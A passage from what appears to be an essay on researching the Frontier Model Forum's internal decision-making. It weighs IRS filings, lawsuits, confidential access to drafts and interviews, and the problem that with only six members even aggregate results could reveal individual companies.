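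The bylaws may be the easiest of the missing records to get. The Internal Revenue Service supplies copies of associations' applications for tax exemption, which can include their governing documents. Egerod and colleagues requested them for 328 associations and received bylaws or articles of incorporation for 112, of which 107 contained explicit voting rules. Anyone could make the same request about the FMF, which could reveal whether its board needs unanimity. The request might fail, since the agency replied that the information wasn't available for most of the other 216 associations.

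Drafts, minutes and votes would be much harder to obtain. Outsiders know about similar quarrels in other industries largely because of lawsuits and regulators. A court case revealed how the steel companies packed the vote on plastic conduit, and INPO's letter about Peach Bottom is available because the utility sent it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The subscribers' lawsuit over the alleged AI slowdown could make emails between companies public. But the FMF isn't a defendant, and a judge might keep commercially sensitive material secret.

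The FMF could instead let a researcher read its drafts in confidence and publish only totals, such as the number of briefs that kept a passage after a member objected to it. With six members, even totals could reveal who objected. If one company objected to a passage on open-weight models, many readers would guess that it was Meta. Interviews have the same weakness, because a quotation from "a board member" has only six likely sources, and people who expect readers to identify them will be careful about what they say.

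The researcher would also depend on the FMF for access, and it might open only the files that make it look independent. She could reduce this risk by choosing the briefs herself, at random, before seeing any records. The FMF could make this easier by promising to release its drafts after perhaps five years, when most of the models they cover will be obsolete. Its lawyers might object, and some of the most useful minutes may never have been written, because a written record of what competitors said to one another could help a plaintiff in an antitrust case.
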